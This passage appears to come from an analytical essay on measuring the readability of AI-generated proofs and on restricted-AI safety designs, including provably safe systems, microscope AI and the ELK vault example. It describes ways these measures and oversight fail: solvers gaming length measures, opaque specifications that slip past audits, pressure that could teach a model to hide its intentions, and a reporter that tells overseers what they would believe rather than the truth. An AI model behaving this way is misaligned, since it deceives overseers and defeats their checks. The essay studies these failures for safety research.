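Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They used grade-school problems from one dataset, so the result may not extend to research mathematics.

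In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied how much reasoning traces help weaker models, on a much larger scale but without human readers. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 models. For problems that all the reasoning models had answered correctly, they gave two weaker models longer and longer opening portions of each trace. Their main score, transfer utility, is the weaker models' average accuracy over these portions. A trace could score well by giving away the answer at the start, but the rankings were similar when they left out the portions that contained the answer.

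Longer traces tended to have higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68 across the study. Magistral Small tied for the second-shortest traces and came last in transfer utility, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote some of the longest and came first. Roytburg and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate models rank lowest in transfer utility, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and came eleventh, but Kimi K2 Thinking was third in accuracy. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show that rewarding brevity caused the differences in transfer utility.

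On maths problems, transfer utility also predicted how well a small model could judge whether a trace was correct. Its rank correlation with precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, was about 0.9. On graduate-level science questions, there was no positive relationship after controlling for length, perhaps because the small models didn't know the facts. A weak model's results in one use can therefore be a poor guide even to its results in another. Using them to predict how a mathematician would do requires a larger assumption, because a mathematician knows more but reads more slowly.

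### Caps and combinations

The cap in LibraryDesignBench could also repair older measures. If a length score stops improving once a proof is as short as a good human proof of 60 lines, a solver gains nothing by cutting it to 5. This removes the incentive to produce extreme outputs, where the correlation with readability is most likely to fail. But the capped score doesn't rank the 60-line proof above the 5-line one, so a solver that habitually writes "omega" will keep doing so. A new theorem also has no human proof to set the cap. The designer could use a machine-written proof, but if it is bloated, the solver can reach the cap without removing the clutter.

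How a designer combines the measures also matters. Suppose a program matches its reference on three measures and is four times as large on the fourth. LibraryDesignBench averages the four ratios, which gives the program 0.81. Using the lowest ratio instead would give it 0.25 and would stop the solver from making up for a bad result on one measure with good results on the others.

Combining measures helps most when one blocks what another lets through. A short proof that uses only existing vocabulary and obvious steps has little room for opaque definitions, dense notation or hidden computation. It can still be unmotivated, but that is a much milder failure than being full of opaque names like "fn_42". For example, a solver might show that a quantity is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, without explaining how it found the squares.

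Wolfram's proof is the harder case because it passes on vocabulary and step size. Only its length could count against it, and there may be no shorter proof to compare it with.

### Optimizing less

A designer can also keep an imperfect measure and optimize it less. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the best few percent of options instead of taking the best one. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, includes her main guarantee.

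A *q*-quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of outputs, such as the proofs a solver writes before any training for brevity. It ranks the outputs by score and draws at random from the top fraction *q* of that distribution. This makes no output more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before, so the expected harm grows by at most the same factor. If one ordinary proof in 1,000 relies on a baffling trick, choosing from the shortest 10 percent raises the risk of getting such a proof to at most 1 in 100. Choosing from the shortest 1 percent raises it to at most 1 in 10. At 0.1 percent the bound reaches 1, so every proof chosen could rely on the trick.

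Quantilization is an attractive answer to extremal Goodhart because the designer doesn't need to know what the tricks look like. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes this use. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reaches a similar result for agents that observe a false reward in some states. Choosing at random among the high-scoring states works well if only a small fraction of all states are corrupt.

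However, a quantilizer is only as good as γ. If the solver's ordinary proofs resemble Gauss's sphere-packing code, the selected ones will too. Using human proofs for γ would help, but it would also reintroduce a human model. MIRI lists the dependence on γ as a weakness and adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition also weakens the guarantee for proofs. Choosing from the top 10 percent in each of eight rounds, as many as Gu and colleagues ran, would multiply the bound by 10 each round, or by 100 million in total.

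*Embedded Agency* warns that a designer can keep lowering a quantilizer's *q* for better scores until the method fails, possibly with no advance sign. Applying a quantilizer to finished proofs is easy, but according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, how to train one is an open problem.

### A separate rewriter

A designer can reward the solver only for correct output and have a second system rewrite the result so that people can read it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this after seeing how many correct answers their prover lost. They also worried that pressure on a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, a risk that a separate rewriter would avoid.

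Kim and Lee tried it with small, older models. A solver trained for correctness answered 57.0 percent of grade-school problems correctly. They then trained a translator in the prover–verifier game, rewarding it for rewriting the solver's solutions convincingly while keeping the solver's answers. Accuracy after translation was 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a single model trained to be both correct and checkable. The single model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of that gap.

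Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the argument leading to it is completely different. The answers matched 99.8 percent of the time. A different argument may be harmless when the aim is to explain a theorem, since the Lean kernel can check the rewritten proof on its own, but it matters if the reader wants to know how the solver reached its answer. The translations generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

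Much of the problem does move to the rewriter, which still needs a reward. If that reward is a token count or a two-part code, the rewriter can use every construction described earlier. But the problem is easier to handle there because the solver keeps its full ability and needs no model of readers, and the designer can try several rewriters on the same proof and discard bad results. Sernau's readers' edition of the Riemann proof came about similarly, after the original proof was complete.

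Rewriting is limited by the rewriter's ability. If the solver's proof contains no idea a person could grasp, the rewriter has to find a different proof, which may require it to be almost as good at mathematics as the solver.

### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Blocks | Still passes | Model of the reader | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | Opaque definitions, most dense notation | Wolfram's proof, overloaded lemmas | Only the library | Robust but too strict for new concepts |
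| Description length under a human-trained model | Odd names and symbols | Familiar text that misleads or explains nothing | Yes, of writers | Promising for mild selection |
| Obvious steps | Hidden computation | Proofs with no visible plan | One fixed limit | Robust for following steps |
| Reuse on unseen problems | Coincidental definitions | Overloaded lemmas, the solver's habits | None | Robust only with fresh, varied problems |
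| Use by weaker agents | Rigid or hidden interfaces | Unreadable contents behind a simple interface | Indirect | Good test of reuse |
| Prover–verifier games | Mistakes that are hard to spot | Checkable steps without an idea | Indirect | Some human evidence, on easy problems |
| Capped combinations | Extreme shortening, trade-offs between measures | Unmotivated proofs | Depends on the parts | Better than any single count |
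| Quantilizers | Rare tricks | Faults common in ordinary output | None, unless γ is human | Limits harm from mild selection |
| Separate rewriter | Loss of the solver's accuracy | Whatever the rewriter's reward misses | In the rewriter | Useful, but needs another measure |

The measures that need no model of the reader can protect a reader's ability to follow steps or reuse results, but none ensures that the reader grasps the idea. The human-trained measures might do better, but only the prover–verifier game has evidence from people after strong optimization, and that evidence is about how well they spot errors.

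### An experiment that could settle the question

Designers could test whether description length under a human-trained model keeps tracking readability as optimization gets stronger, or fails in the same way as a token count. They could take theorems unfamiliar to the readers and produce proofs at four strengths of optimization: no selection, the best of 8 candidates, the best of 1,000, and the output of a solver trained on the score. Testing both measures this way gives seven conditions, since the proofs without selection serve for both.

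Each reader would see only one version of a theorem and do two tasks. The first is to find a planted error without running Lean. Roytburg and colleagues' procedure for planting errors would suit this. A model inserts a mistake partway through a trace and carries it to the conclusion with minimal edits, and the researchers discard versions that change the length by more than 15 percent or contain telltale words. Half the proofs should be intact, so that readers can't do well by objecting to everything. The second task is to prove a related theorem using the same method as the proof they were shown. A control group should attempt this task without having read any proof.

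To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors found from 60 to 45 percent, the designers would need about 170 readings of flawed proofs and 170 of intact ones per condition. Seven conditions would take 2,380 readings, or about 300 people reading eight proofs each, and somewhat more because one person's answers aren't independent. Starting with only the unselected proofs and the two trained solvers would reduce this to about 130 people.

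Some readers should work together, as mathematicians often do with hard proofs. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) proposes a similar test and predicts that people will catch a planted error most often when they work in small groups that must agree, and least often when the trace supports their own earlier answer.

If readers can still find errors and apply the method when given the trained solver's proofs, the first designer is right about solvers of that strength. If both abilities improve under mild selection and then fall, the second is right, and the results show roughly where to stop optimizing. If readers still find errors but can no longer apply the method, the score protects checking but not reuse. The designers should also give the same tasks to several weak AI models. These models could replace some readers in later tests if their results follow the human ones at every level of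 optimization, not only on the mildly optimized proofs.

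## Which restricted-AI designs depend on these measures

Suppose a restricted AI designs a road bridge with 10,000 irregular struts, and no engineer can explain the placement of any of them. If a checker has accepted a proof that the bridge will carry its loads, engineers may be able to build it without understanding the layout. But the layout won't help them if they want to learn a new principle of bridge design. Structural measures can also matter when people read only a system's answers to plain questions, because designers may have used such a measure in training to make the answers honest.

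The researchers who proposed restricted designs mostly wrote little about readability, so we have to infer how far each design depends on structural measures, mainly from what people must read before they can use its output safely.

### Designs that replace reading with a proof

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want powerful AI systems to run only code that comes with a proof of its safety (*Provably safe systems*, 2023). Under their proposal, AI would discover useful methods, write them as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets a formal specification. Secure hardware would block any code without such a proof. They concede that people won't understand proofs about systems this complicated, but say we "only need to understand the specs and the proof verifier". One verifier for the proof language Metamath is only 300 lines of Python.

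Their argument depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, while the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to its length. The system that finds the proof can't make the verifier accept a false theorem, however clever or dishonest the system is.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) put this and related proposals into a common framework with three parts. A world model describes how the system's output affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the output meets the specification according to the world model. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof "concise enough that humans can read, understand, and check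 it". They add in a footnote that level 9 is enough for formal proofs.

The bridge's engineers would therefore have to read the specification of its loads and the model of its steel and foundations, and trust the verifier. They would not have to read the proof, so a ten-million-line proof would be as useful to them as a ten-page one.

Modularity is still useful in these designs, but to the prover instead of the reader. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a proof of length 2*n* into two independent halves reduces the search from about 2²ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. With *n* = 20, the number of candidates falls from about a trillion to about two million. The halves don't have to make sense to anyone, and the designer can tell that a split worked because the prover finishes.

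### What people still have to read

A proof of safety is only as good as the specification and world model it relies on. Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep the specification "in the hands of humans, but assisted by AGI", where AGI means AI with general human-level ability. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for specifications, one of the higher levels is a specification whose parts are "all human audited, but synthesised by AI".

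An opaque definition does more damage in a specification than in a proof. Suppose the bridge's one-line specification is that no strut exceeds its stress limit under any admissible load, but an AI assistant has defined "admissible load" in 300 lines that cover traffic and wind and omit a crowd walking in step. The verifier correctly accepts the proof, and the finished bridge sways dangerously on the day of a marathon. An indifferent solver told to save steel would tend to find such a design, because the specification doesn't require the extra steel needed to withstand a crowd. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this kind of problem and warn that Goodhart's law applies to proxies for harm. An audit could easily miss the omission, since even the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups are hard to inspect.

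Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model should ideally be interpretable too, and they suggest two ways to achieve this when a machine writes it. Language models trained on human code may write models that are "interpretable by default", for which they cite work by Grand and colleagues, the source of the label "fn_42". Designers could also favour theories that can be translated into natural language and back with little error. This second test is a structural measure of readability because it needs no reader. It would exclude theories that nobody can put into words. But "multiply the seventh quantity by 0.83 and subtract the square of the twelfth" can be translated both ways without error, and an engineer who reads it still doesn't know what either quantity represents.

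Their plan for training a system to translate mathematics into formal language uses a form of reuse count. A translation counts as correct if the prover can prove the translated statement and that statement is as useful for proving other results as the original was. A slightly weaker statement could pass this test, since it would be easier to prove and might be useful nearly as often. That would be a nuisance in a mathematics library, but if designers used the same translator for safety specifications, it might weaken "any load the bridge could plausibly face" without anyone noticing.

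Small errors in the world model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a bridge meant to last 100 years, a one-in-100,000 chance of error each day makes that bound about 69 percent. People have to estimate ε by examining and testing the model, because the proof gives no information about it.

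*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's doubt that a safety proof would still be relevant "when physics next gets revised". The objection is weak for bridges, because nobody expects new physics to change how steel bends. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification could require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. They acknowledge a more serious gap for molecules, whose toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. A guarantee for a new protein would therefore rest on a biological model that is much harder to audit than a model of steel.

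Restricted-AI designs depend least on readability when people can write the whole specification themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include computers that nobody can log into without valid credentials. In 2023 they thought the hard steps were writing the code and finding the proof. The Riemann proof suggests that AI systems have since become much better at finding enormous proofs, so reading the specification may now be the harder part.

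### Designs whose output is knowledge

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 percent. That theory helped with every bridge, whereas a proof about one bridge protects only the people who cross it. Some restricted AI designs are meant to produce general knowledge like that theory.

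Microscope AI is the clearest example. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version in which designers train a network to predict some set of data, then use transparency tools, which reveal a network's inner workings, to find out what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make decisions, and the network never acts. If they can't understand what the tools extract, the project produces nothing they can use.

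Hubinger asks whether better human understanding would be enough to replace AI agents economically, and how expensive the extraction would be. He doesn't propose a test of whether people have understood the result. The makers of an extraction tool would need one, and might be tempted to choose the shortest description that reproduces the network's predictions. For a network that predicts when bridges fail, that description could be a compact simulation that gives the right answer for every bridge without explaining any of its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) has a similar example of a helpful but opaque instruction: "Run this physics simulation, it's great".

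Hubinger also describes STEM AI, a system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Transparency tools would check that it isn't thinking about anything else. A system that doesn't model people should be much less able to trick them. He doesn't claim that its output would be readable, and for some uses it needn't be. If the system designs a protein to bind to a virus, a laboratory can test whether the protein folds and binds as predicted. But those tests cover only effects someone thought to look for, and a biologist who understood the design might think of others. Scientists would also have to understand a theory the system produced before they could build on it.

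Hubinger notes that STEM AI can't help align other AI systems with human wishes, because its safety comes from not modeling people. For the same reason, it can't predict which steps of an explanation a reader will find difficult.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system without goals that outputs only the best available estimates of conditional probabilities. This is meant to leave the system no choice of output that it could use to pursue a goal, however easy or hard the output is to follow. One use is as a guardrail that could block another AI's action whenever the probability of harm was too high, and nobody would need a short or structured explanation of that probability.

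Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to speed up research and infer latent causes, the unobserved causes behind the data. People need to know what such a cause is before its probability is informative. The translation test described above comes from an approach to inferring theories, which Dalrymple and colleagues connect with Bengio's earlier work. In that approach, a structural measure would help decide which theories people see.

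### Audits without a model of the auditor

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the general case for systems like STEM AI in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI system that designs a city's transit network, and experts who inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has learned what experts approve of, the design may look good because the system aimed for their approval. If the system knows only about transit, the experts' approval is better evidence that the design is good.

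Suppose, for illustration, that one design in five is good and experts approve 80 percent of the good ones.

| System and output | Bad designs approved | Approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|
| Models the experts | 60% | 25% |
| No human model, readable designs | 10% | 67% |
| No human model, unreadable designs | 80% | 20% |

In the last row, the experts can't tell good designs from bad ones, so they approve both equally often. The audit is still independent, but their approval provides no information. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore need designs that experts can judge for their argument to work, but they don't discuss how a system with no knowledge of its readers would produce such designs.

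Designers who want to keep information about people out of an AI could use structural measures, but several of the more robust ones bring that information back in. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to keep out in any case. A transit network is designed for human passengers, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them.

Kumar and Garrabrant also describe a slower way for approval to influence a system. If designers reject odd-looking output, adjust the system and try again, they gradually select for output that passes their inspection, whether or not it is good. A team that tried 20 structural measures and kept the one that produced the clearest-looking designs would be doing the same thing. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure much weaker than training on approval directly. Even so, designers of a system without a human model can't safely tune its measures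 by eye, and they have no other easy way to find out whether the measures work.

### Complexity penalties and honest answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, study a case in which people don't need to understand the system's plans. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after sequences of actions, including ones that steal the diamond and tamper with the camera. To forecast the faked video, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Designers therefore train another component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

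People can provide correct answers only for simple situations, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms, while the human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only in the cases where the answer matters most, when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice.

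A penalty on the reporter's complexity may not favour the honest translator, even though the predictor has already worked out what happened and the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. The translator has to map the predictor's concepts to ours, so it can become more complex as the predictor does. The simulator needs only the video and a model of the person, and neither has to become more complex.

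Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits, and the translator takes 100 bits for each quantity in the predictor. With 10,000 quantities, the translator takes 1 million bits, and the penalty favours the honest translator. With a million quantities, it takes 100 million bits, and the penalty favours the simulator. A designer who tested the penalty only on small predictors would see it succeed every time. A penalty on computation time can fail for a similar reason.

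Christiano and colleagues then consider penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on the details of one predictor. For example, it might detect the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th quantities are equal, which would be meaningless in any other predictor. A simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way, so it should incur a larger penalty. But a simulator could avoid this penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsensical answers when used with a different one. That description can be short even if the predictor is a huge simulation, as long as a few physical laws govern it.

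Other researchers suggested detecting a simulator by measuring how much it helps predict people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a simulator so obfuscated that extracting a usable model of a person from it could be harder than building one from scratch.

These counterexamples show that the penalties can fail, but they don't show how often that would happen. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can think of one plausible failure. They believe that penalties on computation time give the translator a real advantage. They also describe their argument against another proposal, which checks answers for consistency, as "very far from watertight".

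Restricting the AI changes the comparison in both directions. A system that has never modelled people would have to learn the human simulator from the training answers alone, which makes the simulator harder to find. But those answers are data about what people believe, so training the reporter on them weakens the restriction. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists severe "ontology mismatch", a large difference between the AI's concepts and the person's, among the conditions that make the problem hard. A system that has learned nothing from human writing would probably have a larger mismatch and so need a longer dictionary.

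In the bridge example, the predictor might track stress in a million small pieces of steel and forecast the readings of the safety gauges. An inspector asks whether the main cable is sound. If the cable is corroding inside its cover while the gauges still look normal, the translator answers no, and the simulator answers yes because an inspector would think so. The inspector sees only one word in either case, and may be relying on a complexity penalty without knowing it.

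### Studying or explaining an opaque output

Defenders of these designs can reply that unreadable output is only a temporary problem, because people can study it for as long as they like or have another system explain it. Tegmark and Omohundro favour the second option for neural networks. They would give another AI full access to the trained network and have it extract what the network knows, because a system able to turn all its own knowledge into code might need human-level intelligence, which could come too late to be useful for safety.

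Slow study works only if there is an idea to find and people can wait to use the output. Wolfram's proof has gone 25 years without being understood. A city might wait two years for a bridge, but doctors would be reluctant to hold back a protein that seemed to cure a disease. If they use it before anyone understands it, they have to rely on tests or a guarantee for its safety.

A separate explainer, like a separate rewriter, can exploit any structural measure that designers use to reward it. If they reward it for people's approval instead, Kumar and Garrabrant's worry applies to the explainer, which learns what looks like a good explanation. The project then includes an AI that learns about people, even if the solver doesn't.

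An explanation of a proof is easier to check than an explanation of a design. Lean can verify a rewritten proof, but it can't check whether an explanation of a bridge's struts gives the real reason they hold the bridge up. Engineers could test that explanation by using it to predict which struts the bridge can lose, then removing those struts in a simulation. If their predictions were no better than before they read the explanation, they learned nothing useful from it about the bridge's strength.

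The reply works best for designs with a guarantee, because people can use the output while they study it, provided they have read the specification properly. It doesn't help microscope AI, whose only purpose is to explain an opaque system.
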